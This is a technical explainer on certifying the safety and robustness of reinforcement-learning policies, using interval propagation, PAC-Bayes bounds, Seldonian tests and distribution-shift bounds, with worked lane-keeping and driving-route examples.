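Suppose a unit in a neural network computes 2x − y, where x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6. The output is smallest when x is smallest and y is largest, which gives 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, and largest in the opposite case, which gives 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. It therefore lies in [1.2, 1.8]. A ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with 0, leaves this range unchanged but would turn [−0.3, 0.5] into [0, 0.5]. Applying such rules layer by layer gives a range for every output of the network. This method, called interval bound propagation, takes about twice as much computation as evaluating the network on a single input.

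Intervals are the simplest case of abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977 for analysing computer programs. The theory allows any way of describing a set of values, as long as every operation produces a description that includes all possible results. Bounds computed this way are sound, but they can be loose because the description may also include impossible results. For example, if x lies in [0.9, 1.1], the interval rule for x − x gives [−0.2, 0.2], although the answer is always 0.

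### How ranges widen over several steps

To certify an episode, the computer feeds the range of actions into the environment model, feeds the resulting range of states back into the policy, and repeats this for every step. Suppose a car is s metres from the centre of its lane, measures this offset with an error e of up to 0.1 metres, and steers back by half the measured value. The action is then a = −0.5(s + e), and the next offset is s + a.

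Substituting the action into the second formula gives 0.5s − 0.5e. Each step halves the offset and adds at most 0.05 metres, so a car that starts in the centre stays within 0.1 metres of it. Interval propagation instead calculates a range for a and adds it to the range for s. If s is at most h metres from the centre, the limit it gives for the next step is 1.5h + 0.05 metres.

| Step | Largest possible offset (m) | Limit from intervals (m) |
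|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.088 | 0.238 |
| 5 | 0.097 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 5.67 |

After ten steps, the intervals include positions in a field beside the road, because they pair a car at the left edge of its range with the steering action for a car at the right edge, an impossible combination.

More precise methods track how the action depends on the state. CROWN, a widely used algorithm, bounds each output by linear functions of the inputs, so that terms can cancel as they do in 0.5s − 0.5e. A zonotope describes a set as a midpoint plus a sum of error terms, each between −1 and 1, and the same error term can appear in both the state and the action. Either method gives the exact limits in the lane example. With a real network, the limits are still somewhat loose because a straight line only approximates a ReLU unit whose input may be positive or negative.

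Another remedy is to split a range into pieces. For example, the band within 0.12 metres of the centre can be divided into pieces 0.02 metres wide. For a car in the piece between 0.10 and 0.12, the interval rule gives an action between −0.11 and 0, and a next offset between −0.01 and 0.12. For the other pieces, the next offset is also within the band. A car that starts in the band therefore never leaves it, so the calculation for one step covers a drive of any length.

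### CAROL's learned model and training signal

The lane example relies on a known equation for the car's motion. Such an equation is usually unavailable in reinforcement learning, so Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, learn a model of the environment together with the policy. Their method, CAROL, certifies the expected reward when an attacker may change every number in every observation by up to ε.

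In the paper's worked example, the state starts at 1 and the action equals the observed state. Each reward is the state plus the action, and the next state is the same sum plus random noise that averages 0. The attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.5. Ignoring the noise, the first action lies in [0.5, 1.5], so the first reward and the next state both lie in [1.5, 2.5]. The second observation and action then lie in [1, 3], so the second reward lies in [2.5, 5.5]. The total reward over two steps is between 4 and 8, compared with 6 without an attack, and the certified reward is the lower bound, 4.

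For a learned model, CAROL draws a starting state and the random noise for a whole episode, then propagates ranges with that noise held fixed. It repeats this many times and averages the lower ends of the reward ranges, which gives a worst case over attacks, averaged over starting states and noise. The calculation assumes the strength of the noise does not depend on the state or action.

During training, CAROL calculates the gap between the ordinary reward in the model and the lower bound, and increases the penalty on this gap until it falls below a chosen limit. Because the interval rules are differentiable, the usual training algorithm can adjust the network's weights to narrow the gap. CAROL raises ε gradually from almost zero and computes the bound for one step at a time during training, although the final certificate covers several steps. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based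 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later used zonotopes to train both the policy and the network that estimates its return.

### How model error enters the guarantee

A learned model is never exact. Suppose its prediction of the next state is within ε_E of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ_E. CAROL widens every predicted state by ε_E, so the ranges contain the real states for all T steps with probability at least (1 − δ_E)ᵀ. The theorem of Yang and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reward under the worst attack is at least

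R̂ − √(V/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ) C,

where R̂ is the average lower bound from N sampled episodes and V is the variance of those bounds. The first deduction allows for a lucky sample. The second allows for episodes in which the model is wrong by more than ε_E, and C limits how far the calculated bound can then exceed the real reward. The guarantee is only probabilistically sound because the sample may still be misleading and because the size of the model error is itself a statistical estimate.

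The deduction for model error can be very large. Yang and colleagues set δ_E to 0.1 in their experiments. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, C is at most T. Over ten steps, the probability that the model stays within its error limit at every step is only guaranteed to be at least 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the deduction can reach 6.5 out of a possible 10. Over 20 steps, it can reach 17.6 out of 20. A smaller δ_E would reduce the deduction, but it requires a larger ε_E, which widens the ranges.

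The certified rewards that Yang and colleagues report are values of R̂, which include the widening by ε_E but neither of the deductions. The theorem also assumes that the error limit holds for every state and action, but the experiments estimate that limit from the 20% of recorded data not used to train the model. A policy that visits other states may encounter larger errors.

### CAROL on four simulated robots

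Yang and colleagues trained policies for four walking and running robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They compared CAROL with SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, which are versions of the SA-MDP and RadialRL methods from the CROP experiments. SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO limit the effect of an attack on individual steps. The table shows average rewards over 100 episodes, without an attack and under an attack designed to change the action as much as possible.

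| Robot | Attack size | CAROL | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,290 → 3,201 | 3,424 → 3,214 | 3,547 → 3,100 |
| Ant | 0.05 | 5,697 → 5,362 | 5,369 → 5,327 | 4,694 → 4,479 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.075 | 5,822 → 3,962 | 3,194 → 3,232 | 3,687 → 3,410 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 3,784 → 3,774 | 4,272 → 4,444 | 2,935 → 3,023 |

CAROL had the highest reward under attack in Ant and HalfCheetah, was almost level with SA-PPO in Hopper, and was clearly behind it in Walker2d. Its lead in Ant and HalfCheetah is smaller than the variation between episodes. The algorithm that CAROL extends has no protection against attacks, and its reward in Ant dropped from 4,052 to 406 under attack.

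CAROL's advantage in certified reward was more consistent. Yang and colleagues trained five new environment models on data from random policies and used them to certify the policies from all three methods. CAROL's certified reward per step was higher than either baseline's, partly because only CAROL trains for a bound on accumulated reward.

These certificates cover attacks that make changes of up to 1/255 (about 0.004), 13 to 19 times smaller than those in the table. They also cover only short stretches of an episode that can last 1,000 steps. CAROL could no longer certify a good reward for Ant at 10 steps or for HalfCheetah at 20. Setting the model error to zero raised the certified rewards but hardly changed the pattern, so much of the difficulty comes from the attacks and the widening ranges.

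### Closed-loop verification in 2026

Much recent work on neural network verification checks one decision at a time. A typical check is that a robot never chooses to drive forward when its sensors show an obstacle directly ahead, even with some sensor error. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe these tools as the most mature but caution that a policy can pass at every step and still fail because small errors accumulate. Verification over several steps has to include the environment, and the bounds loosen as the number of steps grows.

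In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) built CLIPPER, one of the strongest current tools for this. The user supplies equations for the system's motion, and CLIPPER encloses each nonlinear equation between linear bounds. Its bounds for the network have the same form, so it can track how state and action depend on each other across time steps. If the resulting bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the range of a state variable or treats the positive and negative inputs of a ReLU unit as separate cases. It repeats this until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

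A proof must show that the system reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states from every starting state in a given set. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, the proof certifies a return of 1 for all of these starting states. The table compares the results with those of CORA, the strongest competitor, on the eight test problems where the property appears to be true. Times are in seconds.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
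|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| Oscillator (TORA 1) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | No proof |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof |

An older tool, OVERTVerify, took four and a half hours on the unicycle. None of the six tools in the comparison could certify the quadrotor or the spacecraft. The networks are also small. The cruise control network has five layers of 20 units, and others have two layers of 25 units or three layers of 100, 100 and 20 units.

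CLIPPER is slower than CORA on the unicycle and the navigation problems, probably because it reports the possible states at each step as a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the possible states form a square and the motion rotates it by 45 degrees, the smallest such box around it is 1.41 times as wide as the square. Ten such rotations, with a new box after each, would make the box 32 times as wide as the original square. CORA uses zonotopes, which can rotate with the set of possible states.

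Policies for more complex robots still receive weaker guarantees. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) bounds the outputs of a navigation policy when its observations contain errors, and uses small networks because larger ones take more computation to verify. It does not bound the reward over a whole journey. Most methods also assume known dynamics or an accurate approximation of them. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that fully known, deterministic dynamics are rare in complex tasks where the policy observes only part of the state.

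### Certificate-guided evaluation of generalisation

A function that measures progress towards a goal can replace the calculation of ranges over many steps. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) uses such a function to compare how well policies handle new tasks. It covers families of reach-avoid tasks, such as driving a car around an obstacle to a goal, where the start and goal move one unit left from each task to the next.

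The function C(s, i) assigns a number to state s in task i, and has to meet four conditions:

1. C is at least 0 at every safe state along the demonstration trajectories.
2. Until the trajectory reaches the goal, C falls by more than some fixed amount at each step without dropping below 0.
3. C is lower at the start of each task than at the end of the previous one.
4. C is negative at every unsafe state.

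If C starts at 10 and falls by more than 0.5 per step, the trajectory must reach the goal within 20 steps, since C would otherwise become negative. The trajectory also avoids all unsafe states, because C is negative there. Subramanian and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that every demonstration trajectory solves its task if such a function exists.

In practice, they trained a neural network to approximate C, using successful and unsuccessful trajectories from a planner. They then ran a policy on unseen tasks and counted the states at which it violated a condition. For the car, they used five training tasks and 15 unseen ones, with ten repetitions. They also tested two kinds of robot arm. They compared standard learning algorithms with several designed to generalise, and found that algorithms with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks. Without obstacles, two of the methods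 designed to generalise, GenRL and VariBAD, consistently had few violations. With obstacles, most algorithms did poorly, and some runs had violation rates above 90%.

This method tests a policy rather than certifying it, because the theorem covers only the demonstration trajectories. A trajectory on a new task shows what happened from one starting state, and a low violation rate does not bound the probability of failure from another. The network for C may also be wrong on tasks outside its training data, so a violation can come from an error in C rather than in the policy. Violations and failures also agree partly by construction, because every step after a collision counts as a violation. Violations are more useful for finding where a policy first stops making progress, which a success rate does not show.

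Turning such a function into a proof requires verifying its conditions for all states in a region, as in the calculation for the 0.12-metre band. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains and verifies such a network simultaneously by computing with sets of states. Verification again requires a model of the dynamics.

### What a model learned on rural roads proves about a city

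A certificate computed from a model of a rural environment holds wherever the model's errors stay within the limit ε_E. Held-out rural data can support this limit for the countryside but cannot show that it holds in the city. Yang and colleagues' certificate covers changes in observations but not in dynamics, which they leave to future work.

An engineer who can bound a change in the dynamics can widen the ranges to include it. Suppose side winds push the car in the lane example up to 0.05 metres sideways in each step. Its largest offset from the centre then rises from 0.1 to 0.2 metres. The same approach works for a heavier load or a wetter road, and it requires no probability distribution over winds, loads or roads.

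Ranges can also cover how other drivers behave. Suppose two cars travel at 15 m/s, and the one in front may brake at up to 8 m/s². The car behind reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², so it travels 26.3 metres before it stops. The car in front travels at least 14.1 metres, so a gap of 12.2 metres is enough to prevent a collision. This proof applies in both the countryside and the city, however often people brake. It does not apply if a city driver cuts in 5 metres ahead, because it assumes a starting gap of at least 12.2 metres.

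As with interval models, widening the ranges does not add pedestrians or trams to a model learned without them. Camera images are also difficult to model because no simple equation gives the image for each position of the car. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) addresses the part of this problem where the camera's position varies within a stated set. Its guarantee is probabilistic and covers the policy's actions, so it does not bound the reward.

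One could check the rural model against recorded city traffic. If the model's error stays within ε_E in 300 independent city transitions, then with 95% confidence it does so in at least 99% of such transitions. Over 50 steps, however, this guarantees only a 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% chance that the error never exceeds ε_E. Raising that chance to 99% would take about 15,000 independent transitions, all with errors within ε_E and recorded in the kinds of situation the policy would encounter.

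## Guarantees from a sample of training environments

Ordinary statistics can turn a record of completed drives into a bound on the failure rate without a model of the environment, which certificates computed from ranges require. The bound applies to new environments from the same source as the sample. Its strength depends on the number of environments in the sample and on whether the developer also used them to choose the policy.

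### What 300 completed routes prove

In the running example, a finished policy drove 300 rural routes, each an independent draw from the training distribution, and completed them all. Let q be its unknown failure rate on such routes. The chance of completing one route is 1 − q, so the chance of completing all 300 is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

With 95% confidence, the policy's failure rate on further rural routes is at most about 1%, because a policy with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing this record. After n trials without a failure, this limit is approximately 3/n.

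The probability that this particular policy fails on fewer than 1% of routes also depends on how good such policies usually are, so it can differ from the 95%.

The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the calculation to records with failures. It is the highest failure rate at which the policy would still have a 5% chance of doing at least this well. One failure in 300 routes raises the bound to 1.6%, and three failures raise it to 2.6%. The bound is valid for any number of trials, but the common normal approximation can overstate the confidence when the sample is small.

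Hoeffding's inequality also covers returns with more than two possible values. If returns lie between a and b, then with probability at least 1 − β the true average is at least

sample average − (b − a) √(ln(1/β)/(2m)),

where m is the number of rollouts. For the 300 clean routes, this limits the failure rate only to 7.1%. The inequality has to hold for every distribution between a and b, including those that vary far more than the results of a car that almost never fails.

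These limits say nothing about city routes, where the failure rate could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

### Choosing a policy on the same routes

The calculation also assumes that the developer fixed the policy before the 300 drives. Suppose the developer instead tries 50 policies on the same routes and keeps one with a clean record. Any of the 50 could pass by luck. To keep the total probability of error at 5%, the developer can allow each policy an error probability of 0.1%, which raises the limit on the failure rate to 1 − 0.001^(1/300), or 2.3%. The limit rises slowly as policies are added because it depends on the logarithm of their number.

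A neural network has continuous weights, so training chooses among infinitely many policies and this division no longer works. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") solves the problem by replacing the number of policies with a measure of how far training moved from a starting point fixed in advance.

### PAC-Bayes control

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) applies this theory to robots by treating each environment as a single training example. A policy's trajectory in an environment incurs a cost between 0 and 1, just as a classifier's label for an image incurs a loss if it is wrong. Theorems about the loss on new images therefore also apply to the cost in new environments. The dynamics and sensors can be arbitrarily complicated, because the proof uses only the final cost.

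For the analogy to work, the policy and the environment together must determine the cost. Majumdar and colleagues therefore count every source of randomness, such as the starting position or a gust of wind, as part of the environment. In *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) similarly separate the random numbers from the rest of the process, so that the trajectory is deterministic once those numbers are known.

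PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a probability distribution over policies. Before looking at any training environment, the developer chooses a prior P₀. Training then produces a second distribution P, called the posterior, which can be any distribution and need not follow from Bayes' rule. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N training environments, every P satisfies

average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training environments + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)).

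Training weakens the guarantee as it moves P away from the prior P₀, because the KL divergence between them grows. If the prior gives 50 policies equal probability and training puts all the probability on one of them, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9. For a neural network, P₀ and P can be normal distributions over the weights. If each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both distributions, moving the mean of one weight by 0.1 from its prior value adds 0.5 to the divergence.

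With N = 1,000, a divergence of 10 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.75, and the square root is √(18.75/2,000) ≈ 0.10. A policy distribution that fails in 5% of the training environments therefore fails in at most about 15% of new ones, with 99% confidence.

| Training environments | Divergence | Added to the training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.066 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.233 |
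| 10,000 | 10 | 0.032 |

A tighter version of the theorem uses the fact that rare failures vary less than frequent ones, much as the Clopper-Pearson bound improves on Hoeffding's. In the example with 5% failures, it lowers the limit from 15% to about 10%. Majumdar and colleagues use the simpler formula for training and the tighter one for the final certificate.

Training minimises the right-hand side of the bound, so a change to the policy helps only if it reduces the training cost by more than it adds to the divergence term. For a finite list of policies, this is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. For neural networks, the algorithm adjusts the means and variances of the weights by gradient descent. Because a collision either happens or doesn't, it provides no useful gradient. The algorithm therefore trains on a smooth substitute, such as the smallest distance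 to an obstacle, but calculates the final bound from the actual collisions.

The guarantee averages over both environments and policies. At deployment, the robot draws a policy at random from P, and it may draw one that is worse than average. Majumdar and colleagues suggest extending the method to deterministic policies, which may be preferable where safety matters.

### Guaranteed and measured success rates

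Majumdar and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated vehicle with a depth sensor, which had to drive among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders without a collision. The method chose a distribution over 50 simple steering rules. The team then tested this distribution in 100,000 further environments to measure its true success rate.

| Training environments | Guaranteed success rate | Measured success rate |
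|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

More environments improved the guarantee but hardly changed the policy's performance. Majumdar and colleagues also replaced the list of 50 rules with rules that had ten adjustable parameters. With 100 environments, the vehicle then performed slightly better, with a measured success rate of 92.5%, but the guarantee fell to 77.6% because the greater freedom in training weakened the bound.

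In the second test, a simulated robot arm used a neural network to grasp objects. After training on 2,000 objects, it had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6%, and it grasped 82.0% of 1,000 new ones. The same network trained without the divergence term grasped 78.0%. Sampling error alone is a little over one percentage point for each of these rates, so the difference is modest evidence that training on the bound also improves performance.

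The third test used a small drone. Training in 1,000 simulated environments gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and the physical drone then completed 18 of 20 flights around obstacles. These flights are too few to confirm the guarantee, since the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the success rate is 72% at 95% confidence. The theorem also covers only new simulated environments. Majumdar and colleagues fitted the simulator to measurements of the drone. The drone had no depth sensor, so a motion-capture system located the drone and the obstacles, and a computer used their positions to calculate what a sensor would have measured. The flights therefore left out the errors of a real sensor.

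Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, combine a PAC-Bayes bound with a safety mechanism. One policy pursues the reward, and a backup policy, which learns to avoid collisions, takes over when the first proposes an unsafe action. After initial training in simulation, a further training stage uses a sample of more specific or realistic environments. The bound is computed from this sample and covers both performance and safety in unseen environments. They also tested the approach on a four-legged robot in real indoor spaces. As with the drone, the guarantee extends to real rooms only if those rooms come from the same distribution as the environments used to compute the bound.

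### New episodes in the same environment

The PAC-Bayesian bound of Zitouni and colleagues is narrower. It covers the average return of policies drawn from P in new episodes of a single Markov decision process, with the same starting distribution, transitions and rewards as in training. They call these episodes "unseen", a term Majumdar and colleagues use for new environments.

The difficulty is that consecutive steps of an episode are not independent. If a car is in a traffic jam now, it will probably still be in one a second later, so 1,000 steps carry less information than 1,000 independent observations. The bound accounts for this through the mixing time τ, the number of steps after which the state hardly depends on where the episode began. For T episodes and rewards between 0 and R_max, the true average return is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

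√( R_max² (1 − γ²ᴴ) τ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(√2/δ)) / (T(1 − γ²)) )

below the average estimated from the data, where H is the length of an episode. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99, T = 1,000, a divergence of 10 and δ = 0.01, the deduction for long episodes is 8.7 out of a possible 100 if τ is 100, and 27 if τ is 1,000.

Earlier PAC-Bayesian bounds for reinforcement learning were usually vacuous for such values of γ. The data they required grew in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million for γ = 0.99. The corresponding factor for the new bound is 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

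Zitouni and colleagues built the bound into Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Every 20,000 steps, their version collects new episodes, adjusts P to improve the bound and recalculates the certificate. It performed about as well as the standard algorithm on four simulated robots, and the certificates generally became tighter during training.

However, the certificate depends on an estimate of τ, and the bound is invalid if that estimate is too low. Zitouni and colleagues estimate τ from how quickly the correlation between successive rewards fades, compare this with other signals and keep the highest value so far. This is cautious, but it does not guarantee that the estimate is high enough.

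The mixing time also makes the bound awkward to use for a mixture of environments. Treating the choice of route as the random start of each episode puts all rural routes in one large decision process, but the route then influences every step until the episode ends. The mixing time is therefore at least as long as an episode. For episodes of 1,000 steps, the deduction in the example is at least 27.

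### Releasing a policy only if it passes a test

Kostas, Chandak and colleagues (2021), in *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning*, present several classes of algorithms that train on one set of decision processes and give safety guarantees for others from the same distribution. The user defines what counts as safe.

These are Seldonian algorithms, which return a solution only with a probabilistic guarantee that it meets the user's requirements. A typical Seldonian algorithm sets aside part of its data, trains a candidate on the rest and calculates a confidence bound from the reserved part. If the bound meets the requirement, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it reports that it found no acceptable solution. For the car, a developer might reserve the 300 routes and require a failure rate of at most 1%. The algorithm would then reject a policy that failed on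 a single route, because the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.6%.

A developer who plans to retrain and retest after a failure has to divide the 5% error probability among all planned attempts, as with the 50 policies, because every attempt gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck. If each of 20 attempts had a 5% error probability, the probability that an unsafe policy passes at least once could be as high as 100% when the attempts reuse the same routes, and 64% when each attempt uses new ones.

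*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that Seldonian algorithms can certify the solution they return but cannot make an existing policy from another developer safe. The paper proposes a method that filters the actions of such a policy.

Schnitzer and colleagues note that the analysis of Kostas and colleagues is hard to apply in practice because it assumes that the policy's average performance in each sampled environment is known exactly. On a real road network, a developer can only estimate that average from a limited number of drives.

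### A bound within each environment and a bound across environments

Schnitzer and colleagues' certificate combines both sources of error. Suppose a developer samples 200 rural districts and the car makes 1,000 journeys in each. The developer uses the journeys to estimate how well the car performs in each sampled district, and the differences between districts to estimate how much performance varies across the countryside. Adding journeys doesn't make up for sampling too few districts. If the car always fails in 1% of districts, a sample of 200 misses all of them with a probability of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, however many journeys the car makes in each.

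The method first calculates a lower bound on performance in each district that is correct with probability at least 1 − β. For β = 0.0001 and 950 successes in 1,000 journeys, the lower bound on the success rate is 0.92 with Clopper-Pearson and 0.88 with Hoeffding.

For returns with many possible values, the best choice of bound depends on the number of rollouts. Schnitzer and colleagues compare Hoeffding's inequality with two alternatives. Empirical Bernstein bounds use the measured variance, so they are tighter when returns vary little between rollouts. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how many low returns the sample could have missed, and the resulting bound replaces a fixed share of the highest returns with the lowest possible return.

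Suppose that returns can range from 0 to 1,000 but cluster around 600 with a standard deviation of 50. With 100 rollouts, the Hoeffding bound is 215 points below the average, the empirical Bernstein bound 256 and the DKW bound about 150. With 1,000 rollouts, the Hoeffding bound is 68 points below the average and the empirical Bernstein bound only 30. Schnitzer and colleagues also found that, for their simulated robots, DKW was often best with few rollouts and empirical Bernstein with many.

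The second step counts k, the number of districts whose lower bound is below the required performance B. If all n lower bounds were certain to be correct, Clopper-Pearson could be applied again, with districts in place of journeys. But some of the n − k districts that seem good enough may have a bound that is too high. Theorem 5.1 therefore requires only some number K of these bounds to be correct and counts all other districts as failures. The certified risk ε solves

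Pr(at least K of the n − k bounds are correct) − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = Pr(at most n − K failures in n districts),

where each bound is correct with probability 1 − β on the left and each district fails with probability ε on the right. With probability at least 1 − δ, a new district then has a performance of at least B with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The division by n + 1 pays for trying every value of K and keeping the best result.

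Suppose n = 200, β = 0.0001, δ = 0.01 and every lower bound is above B. The probability that all 200 bounds are correct is only 98%, which is too low to use K = 200. The best choice is K = 198, which counts two districts as failures and gives ε = 7.2%. If ten of the lower bounds are below B, ε rises to about 15%.

If the developer knew the exact performance in all 200 districts and none fell below B, the risk would be at most 2.3%. Part of the difference comes from β. Reducing β to one in ten million makes K = 200 possible and lowers ε to 5.1%. It also lowers the bound in each district, but only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of β. For a district with 1,000 successful journeys, the bound falls from 0.991 to 0.984. The developer has to choose β without looking at the rollouts, but the theorem allows a search over K afterwards.

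### BridgeWorld, Cheetah, Walker and Zones

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the certificate on four families of simulated environments, with β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01.

- In BridgeWorld, an agent on a grid crosses one of two slippery bridges. The probability of slipping lies between 0.2 and 0.3 on the left bridge and between 0 and 0.2 on the right one.
- Cheetah and Walker are running and walking robots whose mass and body size vary. Each can be as low as 0.37 times or as high as 2.7 times the standard value.
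- In Zones, a robot has to visit coloured areas and avoid others, following instructions in a formal language. Both the instructions and the positions of the areas vary.

In BridgeWorld, they used 200 environments with 1,000 rollouts each, and the certificates correctly ranked the policy that took the right bridge above the one that took the left. For the other three, they compared samples of different sizes, up to 200 environments with 1,000 rollouts each. The certified share of environments was always lower than the share in their much larger reference evaluation, and the two were especially close for performance levels that nearly all environments reached.

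The sample size also limits the share of environments that the theorem can certify, even if the policy never fails. With these values of β and δ, the limit is about 80% for a sample of 50, 88% for 100 and 93% for 200. Computing a certificate takes roughly a hundredth of a second, so rollouts take up nearly all of the time.

The method gave tighter guarantees than the 2024 interval-model certificate from the same samples, and its advantage grew when Schnitzer and colleagues enlarged the BridgeWorld grid. An interval model divides its permitted error among all transitions, so its guarantee loosens in larger environments, while the rollout-based bound depends only on the returns.

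### Independent and identically distributed environments

All of these guarantees for new environments assume that the sample is i.i.d., meaning that each environment is an independent draw from the distribution that will also supply the deployment environments. They require no assumption about the shape of that distribution, which makes them very general, but their validity depends on how the developer collects the sample.

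Environments are not independent when they share a cause of failure. Suppose the car drives its 300 routes over 30 days, ten per day, and always crashes in fog. If 5% of days are foggy, the chance that the test includes no foggy days is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. With 300 independently chosen days, it would be about one in five million. If weather can decide the outcome of a whole day, the clean record counts as only 30 independent trials, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 9.5%.

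Even within the countryside, the sample can also come from the wrong distribution. Test drivers may prefer roads near the depot or cancel drives in heavy snow, and the certificate then covers only roads near the depot in fair weather. A random draw from a complete list of journeys would avoid this, but such lists rarely exist, and even a random draw cannot reflect changes in traffic after the test. In simulation, a random number generator can provide independent environments, and the certificate then covers new environments from the same generator.

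### Guarantees for a shifted distribution

Majumdar and colleagues extend their bound to deployment distributions within a given KL divergence of the training distribution. Let D be the training distribution and D′ the deployment distribution, and suppose that KL(D′‖D) is at most B. Sorting environments into successes and failures discards information, so it can only bring the two distributions closer together. If c and c′ are the failure rates under D and D′, then

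c′ ln(c′/c) + (1 − c′) ln((1 − c′)/(1 − c)) ≤ B.

The PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit on c, and the largest c′ that satisfies the inequality is the certified failure rate in deployment. The same calculation applies to the average cost when costs are between 0 and 1.

The calculation also works for the 300 routes. In the earlier example with quiet and busy roads, the KL divergence of the city from the countryside was 0.154. With c = 0.01, the largest possible c′ is 0.104, so the success rate in the city is at least 89.6%. This bound is slightly better than the 87.7% from the Hellinger bound and much better than the 79% from total variation. As before, the bound assumes that the two places differ only in their mix of quiet and busy routes.

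Majumdar and colleagues tested the extension with simulated obstacles whose radii ranged from 0.1 to 1.1 metres. Small obstacles were more common in training, while all sizes were equally likely in the test, so the average radius was 0.11 metres larger in the test. The divergence between the distributions was at most 0.0819. The last column of the table shows the ordinary guarantee for a sample drawn from the test distribution.

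| Environments in the sample | Guarantee from training environments | Measured success rate after the shift | Guarantee from test environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 72.4% | 91.9% | 83.0% |
| 1,000 | 76.2% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
| 5,000 | 80.3% | 91.8% | 89.0% |
| 10,000 | 81.5% | 92.0% | 90.4% |

Five hundred environments from the test distribution gave a better guarantee than 10,000 from the training distribution, and more training environments could not have matched it. The failure rate before the shift was about 5.6%, and a divergence of 0.0819 could raise it to 17%, so even an unlimited sample could guarantee a success rate of only 83%. The guarantee is low because it covers every distribution within the permitted divergence, including one that gives more weight to exactly the environments where the vehicle fails. The actual shift was much less harmful than that worst case.

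Majumdar and colleagues could calculate B exactly because they had chosen both distributions. For a real city, somebody would again have to estimate or assume B.

An operator who knows how the mix of environments has changed can get a tighter bound than any based on a distance. Suppose that 270 of the 300 clean routes were quiet and 30 were busy. Separate calculations, each with 97.5% confidence, limit the failure rate to 1.4% on quiet routes and 11.6% on busy ones. In a city with 70% quiet and 30% busy routes, the failure rate is then at most 0.7 × 1.4% + 0.3 × 11.6%, or about 4.4%, with 95% confidence. Most of this comes from the busy routes, so testing more of them is the most efficient way to improve the guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* cites a 2022 extension of Seldonian algorithms to a related problem, in which the composition of a population changes between training and deployment.

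Schnitzer and colleagues leave a quantified shift to future work, but the KL inequality can be applied directly to their certificate because an environment either meets the required performance or doesn't. If up to 7.2% of rural districts may fall short and the divergence between the distributions of districts is at most 0.154, the certified risk in the city is about 25%. This calculation adjusts only the final number and doesn't use the differences in performance between districts, which might support a tighter bound.

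### Training on generated environments

A finite sample cannot contain every environment a policy will encounter, but a generative model can produce new ones. DRAGEN, the method in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021), uses such a model to find environments in which the current policy would do badly. It uses a Wasserstein ball instead of a limit on KL divergence, so the ball can include environments outside the sample.

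DRAGEN first trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each environment into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the environment from them. A third network predicts the policy's cost from the same numbers. Training limits how quickly the predicted cost can change with these numbers, so environments with very different predicted costs must lie far apart. The distance between two environments therefore reflects differences that matter to the task. For a robot hand, the width of a mug's opening affects this distance more than the mug's colour does.

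The algorithm starts from a training environment and changes its numbers step by step to increase

predicted cost − λ · distance from the original environment.

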